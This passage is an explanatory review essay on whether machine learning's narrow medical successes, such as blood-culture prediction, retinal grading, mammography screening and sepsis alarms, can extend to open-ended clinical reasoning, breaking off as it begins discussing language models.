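# Can machine learning that excels at narrow tasks be extended to open-ended clinical reasoning?

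## Narrow prediction tasks and clinical reasoning explained

Machine learning uses patterns in recorded data to make predictions about new cases. Its clearest successes in medicine have come on narrow tasks, such as grading a photograph of the retina for damage from diabetes, telling a malignant skin lesion from a harmless one, and finding cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, called tasks like these well defined because developers know the possible inputs and outputs in advance. A task is narrow if it is well defined in this sense and specialists have an agreed way to check the answer. In retinal grading, for example, the input is an image, the output is one of a few grades, and specialists can tell whether the grade is right.

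Most of a doctor's work is less narrowly defined. When someone arrives unwell, the doctor has to work out what to ask, what might be wrong, which tests are worth doing and what to do in the meantime. This thinking is usually called clinical reasoning. It is open-ended because whoever does it must also decide what the question is, what information to seek and what would count as a good answer. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning can be extended from narrow tasks to clinical reasoning.

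A hypothetical 67-year-old woman with an artificial heart valve comes to an emergency department with three days of fever and new back pain. The doctor takes blood for a culture, a test in which laboratory staff incubate the sample and watch for bacteria to grow. Predicting whether the culture will grow bacteria is a narrow task, while working out what is wrong with her and what to do now requires open-ended clinical reasoning.

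### Learning from labelled examples

Predicting whether a blood culture will be positive suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases, each labeled with the recorded correct answer. Hospitals already have thousands of such cases. *Cultryx* (Marshall, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 101,812 adult emergency visits between 2015 and 2025 at which a Stanford doctor had ordered a blood culture. Each visit had one label, positive or negative, and 36 inputs, including age, temperature, blood pressure and routine laboratory results.

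Even this label needed a rule for contamination, because bacteria that live harmlessly on the skin often get into the bottle when the needle goes in. Marshall and colleagues counted a single set of bottles that grew only common skin bacteria as negative, but counted the same bacteria as positive if they grew in two or more sets. This is sensible for most patients but may be wrong for the woman with the artificial valve, since skin bacteria can cause real infections of such valves. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges this weakness in its own labels.

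Other medical labels are much less reliable. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a diagnostic code for pneumonia may mean only that somebody checked for it. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. The current criteria for sepsis in children require a suspected infection, and Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that in practice this means a doctor ordered a test for one. A model trained on that label learns partly to predict when doctors order tests.

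Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. Marshall and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees produce a probability for each patient. Only 7.5% of the visits had a positive culture, so a model that answered "no" for everybody would be right 92.5% of the time but miss every positive culture. To correct for this, they gave the positive visits extra weight.

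A model can also do well on its training cases by learning patterns that exist only in those cases, so researchers test it on new ones. Schinkel and colleagues, working in Amsterdam, randomly assigned 6,421 of 8,027 visits to training and held back the other 1,606. They then tested the model at three more hospitals, one of them in Boston, and finally ran it live on 590 patients without showing doctors the predictions. Their main measure was the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive patient a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.81 on the held-back visits, between 0.75 and 0.80 at the other hospitals, and 0.76 live. This drop is modest, and few such models undergo this much testing.

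Testing a model on unseen cases does not catch every mistake. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths in hospital from all data recorded up to the moment of death. It could learn that a ventilator switched off in the last hour means the patient will die, and so score very well on new cases without making useful predictions.

Acting on a probability requires a cut-off. At a given cut-off, sensitivity is the share of patients with a positive culture whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients with a negative culture whom it clears. Marshall and colleagues chose a cut-off aiming for a sensitivity of 95%, which gave a specificity of 27.9%. For 1,000 patients, this works out roughly as follows.

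| | Culture grows bacteria | Culture does not | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 71 | 667 | 738 |
| Model clears the patient | 4 | 258 | 262 |
| All patients | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 71 out of 75, and specificity is 258 out of 925. Fewer than one in ten flagged patients have a positive culture, because positive cultures are rare. Of the 262 cleared patients, 258 are negative. The hospital could skip about a quarter of its cultures and would miss four positive ones in every thousand patients. With a sensitivity target of 98%, the share it could skip drops from 26.2% to 12.6%. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a missed infection is than a needless test, and Schinkel and colleagues leave the choice to physicians.

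Both measures are also less reliable when calculated from few cases. *Evaluation of machine learning pipeline for blood culture outcome prediction* (2026) describes a trial of two existing models on 59 new samples, ten of them positive, from an emergency department in Perth, Australia. One model flagged eight of the ten positive samples and the other flagged all ten, so the difference between their sensitivities, 80% and 100%, is due to two samples.

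### Language models

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The next word is already in the text, so nobody has to label the right answers, and the training is not tied to any one question. To predict text of all kinds well, the model has to learn a great deal about language, facts and how written medical cases usually unfold. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies, and on people's judgements of which reply is better, until it does what users ask.

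Reasoning models go through a further stage of training in which they work through problems, many with answers that a program can check. This training reinforces the kind of written working that ends in a right answer, and the resulting models write out intermediate steps before they reply. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by 2026, some companies let users switch this deliberation on or off or set its length, while others offered a separate reasoning model. The steps make the answer easier to follow, but they may not be a true account of how the model arrived at it.

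A doctor can describe the feverish woman to a language model in ordinary words and ask it either question without a collection of past cultures for it to learn from, though the reply may be wrong. Marshall and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the records of 112 of their visits and told it to apply published criteria that sort patients by their risk of bacteria in the blood. Two physicians rated the same records, and a specialist settled their disagreements. GPT-5 identified 71.6% of the patients whom this consensus put at intermediate or high risk, against 95.7% for the physicians. The comparison favored the physicians, since the consensus came from their own ratings, but the gap is still wide. GPT-5 typically made the dangerous mistake of putting intermediate-risk patients in the low-risk group.

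### How clinicians describe their reasoning

The health professions have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. In *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 625 papers published between 1968 and 2014. Little more than a third used the phrase "clinical reasoning", and the reviewers counted 110 other terms for it, including "diagnostic acumen" and "pattern recognition". When pairs of reviewers checked a sample of papers for relevance, their agreement ranged from 14% to 71%.

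Clinical reasoning is hard to define partly because some writers use the term for a process and others for its result. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, 2022) shows how this difference affects testing. An exam that marks the final diagnosis treats reasoning as an outcome, while one that follows how a student gathers information treats it as a process. A student can do well on one and badly on the other. Here, clinical reasoning means the thinking by which a clinician gathers information, forms and revises hypotheses, and decides on tests and treatment for one patient.

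The steps of clinical reasoning are less contested than its definition. With the feverish woman, the doctor first asks when the fever started, whether it hurts to pass urine and whether she has had dental work lately, then listens to her heart and checks whether her spine is tender. Most of this information will turn out not to matter. The doctor then summarizes the case as something like "older woman with an artificial valve, three days of fever, new back pain". Educators call this summary a problem representation. Its content matters because a summary without the valve would point towards different diseases.

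The doctor uses the summary to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. This patient's list might include a heart valve infection, a spinal infection, a kidney infection, and influenza combined with a strained back. The doctor then picks tests that will help tell these conditions apart. A kidney infection should show up in the urine, for example, and an infected valve may show on an ultrasound scan of the heart. Teachers sometimes have students do this on paper. *Fostering clinical reasoning ability in preclinical students through an illness script worksheet* describes an exercise in which students summarise a case, rank the three most likely diagnoses, compare each with the summary, and justify every test by what it would help to rule in or out.

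Doctors also need management reasoning to choose tests, treatment and follow-up. It is now a subject in its own right, partly because it often has more than one defensible answer, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) observe in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A blood culture may need more than 24 hours to show growth, according to *Developing Machine-Learning Models to Predict Bacteremia in Febrile Adults*, and the final result can take up to five days. Giving the woman antibiotics before drawing her blood makes the culture less likely to find anything, but waiting too long to give them may kill her. So the doctor draws the blood, decides on treatment without the result, and revises later. If blood and urine both grow *E. coli*, which commonly causes kidney infections but rarely infects heart valves, a kidney infection becomes more likely. If she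 gets worse on treatment, the doctor reconsiders all the possible diagnoses.

### What the open-ended question adds

Set beside the prediction about the culture, the doctor's question makes several further demands.

- Someone has to settle what the question is. Prediction tools for blood cultures are valid only once a physician has already decided to take one, Schinkel and colleagues caution, because their data contain no other patients. Whether the woman's problem is an infection at all lies outside the model.
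- Someone has to choose what to find out. A prediction model receives a fixed set of inputs, and those inputs exist because clinicians thought them worth measuring. In the Amsterdam model, the mere fact that somebody had measured a patient's urea was among the 20 most useful predictors. The model was drawing on the judgement of the staff who ordered the test.
- The candidate answers are not given. The culture is positive or negative, whereas the differential diagnosis has to come from somewhere, and the right entry may be a disease that nobody has yet mentioned.
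- The patient changes. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients, one recovering and one declining, whose measurements coincide at some moment. A model that sees only that moment gives them the same prediction, though one is ready to go home and the other is heading for intensive care.
- Treatment poses a "what if" question, and a good prediction may not answer it. Ghassemi and colleagues recall that people with asthma who were admitted with pneumonia died less often than others, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A model trained on those records learns that asthma is protective. Anyone who used it to decide who needs less care would do harm.
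- There may be no single right answer to record as a label. Two good doctors could differ over whether to start the woman on antibiotics at once, and her own wishes count as well.

Even a perfect prediction of a blood culture's result would settle only a little of what the doctor has to decide. Earlier studies cited by Schinkel and colleagues found that blood cultures affected treatment in 0.18% to 2.8% of emergency patients with suspected infection. Sokol and colleagues use differences of this kind, between a narrow prediction and the wider clinical decision, to sort problems into structured, semi-structured and unstructured ones.

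### Written cases and the first diagnostic programs

Researchers seldom test open-ended reasoning on live patients. They mostly use vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's case, and ask for a diagnosis or a plan. Vignettes are convenient because every solver, human or machine, gets the same facts. But whoever wrote the vignette has already decided which facts are worth including, so the solver doesn't have to do that part of the reasoning.

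The most prestigious source of such cases is a series from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has published since the physician Richard Cabot introduced it in 1923. At each conference, an expert receives the patient's history and early test results, then reasons aloud to a differential diagnosis and a final choice. The hospital then reveals the diagnosis, usually confirmed by pathology. Developers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases for half a century because they are hard and have a definite answer to score against.

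In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), Buckley, Conci and colleagues assembled 7,102 of these conferences into a test for language models, and they acknowledge the drawbacks. The cases are real, but they lean towards rare diseases and odd presentations, and editors have packed them with information to display an ideal piece of reasoning. Language models may also have seen some of the cases and their answers in training, although Buckley and colleagues found similar scores on newer cases that the models were unlikely to have seen. The series also covers diagnosis more than management. For *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers collected 326 of the cases and excluded 23 because they dealt mainly with how to manage the patient.

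The ambition to diagnose by computer is much older than language models. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, set out how symbolic logic, probability and the theory of value could describe the way physicians reason. In the early 1970s, at the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began INTERNIST-1, a program for the whole of general internal medicine. Randolph Miller, who joined them as a medical student, candidly describes what went wrong in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010). The first version reasoned from the mechanisms of disease, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The team turned to hand-written profiles of the findings that occur in each disease, each of which took two to four weeks of full-time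 reading. When they tested the program on NEJM case conferences in 1982, it performed impressively, but it could not represent how severe a finding was, where in the body a problem lay, or the order in which symptoms had appeared. As a result, it treated a new appendicitis and a long-standing bowel disease almost identically. Pople designed a successor to handle these things, but Myers, who had already spent ten years on the profiles, said he did not have enough time left to fill it. The team kept the existing profiles, which have since taken about 50 person-years of work. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed the early developers' over-ambitious idea of what a diagnostic program should be. Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, wrote that few internists used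 such programs, which were still poor at recognising patterns and took no account of how common each disease was.

### The question

Arguments over whether machine learning can reach clinical reasoning tend to confuse the task, the method and the evidence. The task is what needs to be done for the patient, whether that is predicting something about one culture or deciding what is wrong and what to do. The method is how the program acquired its ability, whether from labelled cases, hand-written profiles or general text. Any method can be applied to any task. GPT-5 was tested on a narrow task in the Stanford comparison, and INTERNIST-1 was used for something close to the open-ended task 40 years earlier. The failure of hand-written profiles therefore did not show that computers cannot diagnose, and a limit on supervised classifiers, if there is one, would not necessarily apply to language models.

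Evidence here means what people have observed the program do, and under what conditions. Gordon and colleagues stress that evidence that a test is valid for one purpose does not show that it is valid for another. An exam good enough to decide which medical students pass their paediatrics course does not show which trainee paediatricians are fit to practise alone. A high score on NEJM conferences has the same limitation, because the solver received the facts already gathered and the task ended with a diagnosis. The question is whether any machine-learning method can take a patient such as the feverish woman from her first complaint to a defensible plan, and revise that plan as her condition changes, at least as well as clinicians do, and what we would need to observe to believe that it can.

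## The view that the kind of problem sets the limit

Some people argue that familiar kinds of machine learning cannot be extended to open-ended clinical reasoning, because diagnosing a patient is a different kind of problem from grading a photograph. They accept that the narrow successes are real, but doubt that more data or higher scores on the same sort of test would ever lead to clinical reasoning.

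Sokol and colleagues make the fullest recent case for this view. Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt are computer scientists at ETH Zurich, and James Fackler works in critical care and pediatrics at Johns Hopkins. They want computers in medicine, but they object that most medical AI gives the doctor a finished conclusion to accept or reject. They think this is the wrong thing to build for most of what doctors do.

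### The argument

They make the case over a whole essay, much of it about sepsis, but it comes down to five steps.

1. Machine learning has done best on self-contained tasks, where a model can ignore most of the patient's wider situation.
2. In those tasks specialists agree on the right answer, or at least on how to find it.
3. The setting is also stable, so new cases resemble the old ones from which the model learned.
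4. Much clinical work has none of these features. The doctor reasons from incomplete information, several plans may be reasonable, and the patient's condition changes.
5. A system that returns one "optimal" answer therefore does not fit that work, however well it scores on narrow benchmarks.

For step 2, Sokol and colleagues borrow three classes of problem from research on decision support. A structured problem has a single best solution, which someone could in principle find. A semi-structured problem has several workable solutions, each with advantages and drawbacks, and ranking them takes both analysis and the decision-maker's judgement. An unstructured problem has no generally accepted solution, because the answer depends on individual preferences.

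The woman with the artificial valve has problems of all three kinds. Predicting whether her blood culture will grow bacteria is a structured problem. Deciding whether to start antibiotics now or take more blood samples first is semi-structured, since both delay and haste carry risks. If the valve is infected, deciding whether she should have a dangerous operation is at least partly unstructured, because it depends on what she is willing to go through.

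Step 3 relies on what they call the stable-world principle. A world is stable if the available observations are enough to predict what happens next and the environment does not change in unexpected ways. Chess meets both conditions, but a hospital often meets neither, because much of what matters about a patient goes unmeasured and because diseases, treatments and testing habits all shift. They add that simple rules of thumb can match or beat complex models in unstable settings, and they give heart attack prediction as an example.

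Chess complicates the argument, though, because a position often has several good moves and machines still play well. Sokol and colleagues allow that learning algorithms excel at semi-structured problems as long as the world is stable. Chess is stable, and it also has rules that settle who won, while medicine often has nothing equivalent. If the only problem is that the world changes, developers can retrain their models more often, but retraining will not help if nobody can say which plan was best.

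Disagreement about the best plan also arises in routine cases. Arman Shahriar, a resident physician at the University of Chicago who divides clinical AI into much the same two groups, examines an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. The company K Health tested a tool that questions patients before an online urgent care visit and then recommends a diagnosis and treatment. Most of the 461 visits were for ordinary respiratory and urinary complaints. Experts rated the recommendations of both the tool and the physician as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The tool and the physician differed in 199 visits, and in 114 of these the experts' ratings were far enough apart to require a third expert.

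This supports step 2, but the same study is some evidence against step 5. The experts rated the tool's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the physicians' in 79%. The comparison is weak, because the experts knew which recommendation came from the tool, K Health's own employees took part in the ratings, and the tool had declined to advise on about a fifth of the eligible visits. Still, the tool gave advice that experts mostly accepted, even though there was no single right answer.

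### Two patients with the same numbers

Sokol and colleagues' example of a recovering patient and a declining patient shows how a model can fail even when its predictions are correct on average. Suppose a model uses three measurements taken at noon: heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. One patient's lactate has fallen through the morning from 6 to 5 to 4, while the other's has risen from 2 to 3 to 4. Their heart rates and blood pressures also match at noon, so the model's inputs are the same for both patients.

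If 30% of past patients with these noon readings went on to need intensive care, the model will give both patients a risk of 30%. Suppose half of those past patients were improving, with a true risk of 5%, and half were getting worse, with a true risk of 55%. The 30% estimate is then correct as the group's average but 25 percentage points off for every patient in it, and another million noon readings would not reduce that error.

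Giving the model the morning's readings would help, because the two patients would no longer look the same. Sokol and colleagues agree. They think models that take account of time suit medicine better, and they regret that developers seldom use them. Their example is therefore evidence against a common way of setting up the problem, and most of the blame lies with developers who choose a question because the data are available. Sokol and colleagues also describe a related mistake, in which developers let a model use a laboratory result from the time the sample is taken, hours before the result exists.

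This repair removes only part of the difficulty. The trend is enough for these two patients, but the relevant difference between the next two might be a drug that one of them took last week, or something a daughter mentioned in the corridor. A model with fixed inputs cannot look for such a fact the way a doctor can.

### Retinal photographs and mammograms

Anyone who holds this view has to explain some impressive successes. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published the result that made the retina a standard example. They trained a neural network on about 128,000 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic damage, then tested it on two other sets of photographs, taking the majority view of a panel of ophthalmologists as the right answer. The network's AUC, the measure on which the Amsterdam blood culture model scored 0.81, was 0.99 on both sets.

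A later system issued its results with no specialist checking them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews its main trial, in which 900 people with diabetes had their eyes photographed. The software found 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance for the US regulator. The system fully automates a medical judgement, and the task fits the first three steps closely because the question is the same for every patient, the answer is visible in the photograph, and ophthalmologists broadly agree on how to grade it.

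Stable conditions took more effort to arrange. Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues note in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* (2020) that a Google algorithm for diabetic retinopathy performed poorly in eye clinics in Thailand, where bad lighting changed the photographs even though the disease and the question stayed the same.

Breast screening has the strongest evidence, from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas. With AI support, radiologists' reading work fell by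 44% and they found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard screening.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers are diagnosed between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening as no worse if it produced at most 20% more of these cancers, and the top of the interval falls just inside that margin. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

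Lund University announced the result as fewer missed cancers, and the researchers did count 82 with AI support against 93 without it. But a difference of this size could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that AI support did no harm on this measure and saved a great deal of work. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also tested the software working with radiologists, who still read every mammogram, so it is not evidence that the software could do the job alone.

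Sokol and colleagues think we can learn little about the rest of medicine from such results, partly because those results come from visual work. They cite estimates that doctors in visual specialties such as dermatology and radiology make errors in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with about 15% in many other fields, and they attribute part of the gap to the clearer signal in images. If they are right, machine learning has so far succeeded mostly where doctors already made few errors. That suggests those problems were easier, but it also means other fields have more room for improvement, which is a reason to keep trying there.

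### Sepsis

Predicting sepsis is difficult because no test settles whether a patient has it. A doctor has to decide whether there is an infection, whether an organ is failing, and whether the infection is the cause. Otherwise, it looks like another narrow task, with a yes-or-no question (whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours) and millions of past hospital records.

In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) measured how much specialists disagree. They sent five written cases to physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, and 94 completed the survey. Each case described the whole course of the illness, so the physicians did not have to predict it. For a patient with possible pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock, the most severe category, while 30% chose "none of the above". Agreement across all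 five cases was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.11 without one case that the researchers had designed to be obvious. Physicians who were strongly confident in applying the official definitions agreed no better than the rest. Only about one in six of those invited took part, and the definitions have changed since, but the current ones still depend on a judgement about infection.

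The definitions of sepsis also have problems. Sokol and colleagues object that the 2024 criteria for children require an organ to be failing already, which they compare to diagnosing cancer only once it has spread. Sepsis can also occur when the culture is negative.

Developers of a sepsis alarm must nevertheless pick a definition, and the choice changes how good the alarm appears. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three official definitions, including Sepsis-3, which the model had been trained on.

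| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Sepsis, like a positive blood culture, is rare enough that most alarms will be false, so the low percentages of correct flags do not by themselves show that the answer is disputed. The AUC does not depend in this way on how common the condition is, yet it still ranges from 0.85 to 0.94, and oddly it is highest for a definition on which nobody had trained the model. Each figure in the table measures agreement with a particular committee's rule, so no single one is the model's accuracy at predicting sepsis.

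Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm before Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At the cut-off they tested, the alarm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

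Epic's figure and Michigan's differed partly because the two teams defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Two teams could therefore evaluate the same alarm, calculate correctly and reach very different conclusions about it.

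The first version had a flawed label, and it also used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm, a clinical definition of sepsis and training on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to work through 24 to 69 alerts to catch one case due within the next four hours.

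The alarm improved a great deal even though sepsis remained as hard to define as ever, so the first version's failure supports the argument less than it seems to. The improvement is hard to interpret, however, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Their cases therefore exclude patients whose sepsis went unrecognized and untreated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then make the alert count as correct. The researchers were somewhat reassured that recorded rates of sepsis did not rise after the new version was introduced. A model can evidently predict well despite a disputed label, but it remains unclear how far the model is predicting the disease and how far it is predicting what doctors will do.

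### Limits on prediction

Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, argue for a limit from almost the opposite starting point. They regard medicine, including diagnosis, as fundamentally a matter of prediction, and therefore think machine learning suits it well. But the accuracy of every prediction is limited. Instruments and the experts who write the labels make errors, models simplify the processes they represent, data are scarce or out of date, and some events, such as mutations, may be random. These errors compound the further ahead the forecast is. Weather forecasters, for example, cannot reliably predict severe weather more than two weeks ahead.

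Larger models and more data of the same kind can raise a prediction's accuracy to its ceiling but not past it. Raising the ceiling takes new information, such as a genetic profile of the different cells within a tumor, which can be expensive to get. One estimate from weather research is that instruments with ten times the resolution would extend forecasts by only three to five days. Rosenthal and Sabuncu therefore distrust medical papers that report near-perfect accuracy, and suspect that the researchers simplified the task or let information about the answers leak into the inputs.

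This warning is sensible, but it applies to clinicians almost as much as to machines. If nobody can foresee whether the feverish woman will get worse tomorrow, her doctor can't either. The limit is also hard to use in practice because, as they acknowledge, medical researchers lack tools for measuring it. It probably matters least for tasks like retinal grading, where the answer is already in the photograph, and most for decisions whose results take months to appear.

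Treatment raises a different difficulty because it depends on the "what if" question that a model of pneumonia deaths would get wrong for patients with asthma. Hospital records contain only what happened, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that no number of records can show what would have happened under another treatment. Researchers can estimate treatment effects from records only by adding assumptions from outside the data about what causes what, and most learning algorithms look only for whatever predicts the outcome. Under this objection, unlike the ceiling, the doctor has an advantage over a model trained on records, because the doctor has read about clinical trials and knows some physiology.

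### Models that do not learn a single label

Nearly all the evidence for the argument comes from models trained to predict one label. It is not obvious that the conclusion applies to other models, such as language models, which have also been trained on text about clinical trials and physiology.

*What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, gives a well-known checklist of features that make a task suitable for machine learning, mainly supervised learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large digital collections of examples that pair them, and a clear goal with clear feedback. It should not need long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge or common sense, a detailed explanation of the decision, or special physical skill. It should tolerate some error, and what the model learns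 should not change quickly. Breast screening meets almost all of these conditions, while the care of the feverish woman fails most of them.

Several of these conditions describe supervised learning more than they describe the task. A language model can respond to this woman's case without a collection of paired examples, and reasoning models work through long chains of steps. The output can be a question, a ranked list or a comparison of plans, so step 5 can no longer assume a system that returns one "optimal" answer. A language model can present the case for immediate antibiotics and the case for more cultures, then ask what the patient prefers. Sokol and colleagues' own definition of a semi-structured problem calls for roughly this form of help, although an answer in the right form may still be a bad one.

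Sokol and colleagues mostly criticize classification and regression models, and their argument against those is strong. By the time they published it in 2025, language models had outscored physicians on many written cases. Those results do not refute what they say about classifiers, but they make it hard to extend step 5 to machine learning as a whole.

Some of the limit remains whatever the method. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to find signs such as confusion or suspected infection in doctors' and nurses' notes. This may well improve the predictions, but it cannot settle which definition of sepsis is right, because that is a disagreement among people. Anyone who trains or tests a language model on semi-structured problems likewise has to decide whose judgement counts as correct.

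A problem with several defensible answers is hard to score whether a doctor or a machine answers it. The 94 physicians in Rhee's survey could not agree on cases although they had the whole course of each in front of them. This kind of problem limits what an accuracy score can prove. To conclude that clinicians will do better than machines on such problems, one must also assume that clinicians have some ability machines cannot acquire.

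Sokol and colleagues describe an ability that might seem to qualify. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognize babies who were developing dangerous infections before the blood results came back, but could not explain how they knew. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Other hospitals confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training program. No database contained the nurses' skill, but once the researchers had written it down, it was the sort of thing that a person or a language model could learn from text.

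### Tools that support the doctor's thinking

Sokol and colleagues would rather change the software's purpose. They distinguish full automation from assistance, where the system offers a conclusion for a person to accept or reject, and from augmentation, where it supports the person's own reasoning. They think the choice should be made separately for each part of the work, so a hospital might automate data collection and leave treatment decisions to the doctor. They do not object to automating structured tasks in a stable setting.

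For the rest, they propose several kinds of tool. One would let a doctor project how a patient might fare under different plans. If a test result were missing, it would show the possible results and what could follow from each, with probabilities, instead of filling in a guess. Another would interrupt hasty thinking by pointing to neglected evidence or a rival diagnosis. For the feverish woman, it might raise the possibility of a spinal infection, which nobody had considered. A third would imitate the judgement of individual colleagues, so that a doctor could see where they would disagree. In each case the doctor draws the conclusion and remains responsible for it.

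Nowak, Rosin and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analytics*, give a small example of this approach. To study why some abnormal patches in the mouth turn into cancer, they used records of more than 7,000 visits by nearly 600 patients. They first tried an algorithm that searches for patterns in sequences, but they had too little data and could not make biological sense of its output. They then drew each patient's visits as a row of dots that showed whether the patch was present. Clinicians saw in these rows that some patches persisted, some went away for good, some returned once, and some came and went repeatedly. Checking these patterns against the charts exposed several errors in the data. Nearly all the patches that progressed towards cancer had persisted, which led the group to ask whether the immune system was clearing the unstable ones.

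The software gave no verdict here, and it was useful because the researchers did not yet know what to ask. However, this example comes from research, and the researchers did not test whether such a tool improves anyone's care. Sokol and colleagues report no experiment either. They cite early research on tools that explain their predictions, which found that explanations can reduce some reasoning errors and make others worse.

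Their main proposal also runs into one of the difficulties they want to avoid. A tool that shows how the woman would fare with and without immediate antibiotics has to estimate the effect of antibiotics on her, which Wilkinson and colleagues say cannot be done from records alone. If the estimate is wrong, it will mislead a doctor who reasons carefully from it, just as a wrong recommendation would mislead a doctor who accepted it. And where no specialist is available, the tool may need to give a verdict, as in the retinal trial, where the software replaced a reading that patients would otherwise have had to get from an eye doctor.

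## The view that language models have already passed the limit

Some researchers could accept most of what Sokol and colleagues say about classifiers and still think that language models have overcome the problem. On this view, a general-purpose model can already do open-ended clinical reasoning better than most doctors, at least when the case is presented in writing. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) made the boldest case for this view in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The team, mostly physicians and computer scientists in Boston and at Stanford, ran six experiments on an OpenAI model and concluded that it surpassed expert physicians at both diagnosis and management. They added that the challenge Ledley and Lusted set in 1959, to reason through complex written cases, "has now been consistently met". *Science* published the study in April 2026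 under a title that no longer included the word "superhuman".

### Why broad training might be enough

The Stanford blood culture model can't predict whether the feverish woman has a kidney infection, because its training labels are only culture results. Her doctor faces dozens of such questions in an afternoon, and some involve situations too rare for anyone to collect thousands of labeled examples.

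Training on text needs no such labels. Suppose a published case describes an older patient with an artificial valve, fever and back pain, and then continues "an ultrasound scan of the heart showed". To predict the next words well, a model must have learned that artificial valves get infected, that doctors look for this with ultrasound, and roughly what they tend to see. The next page might teach it something else, such as when to stop a blood thinner before surgery. Doctors also write down much of their reasoning in textbooks, case reports and the NEJM conferences, so the text includes arguments for and against a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis.

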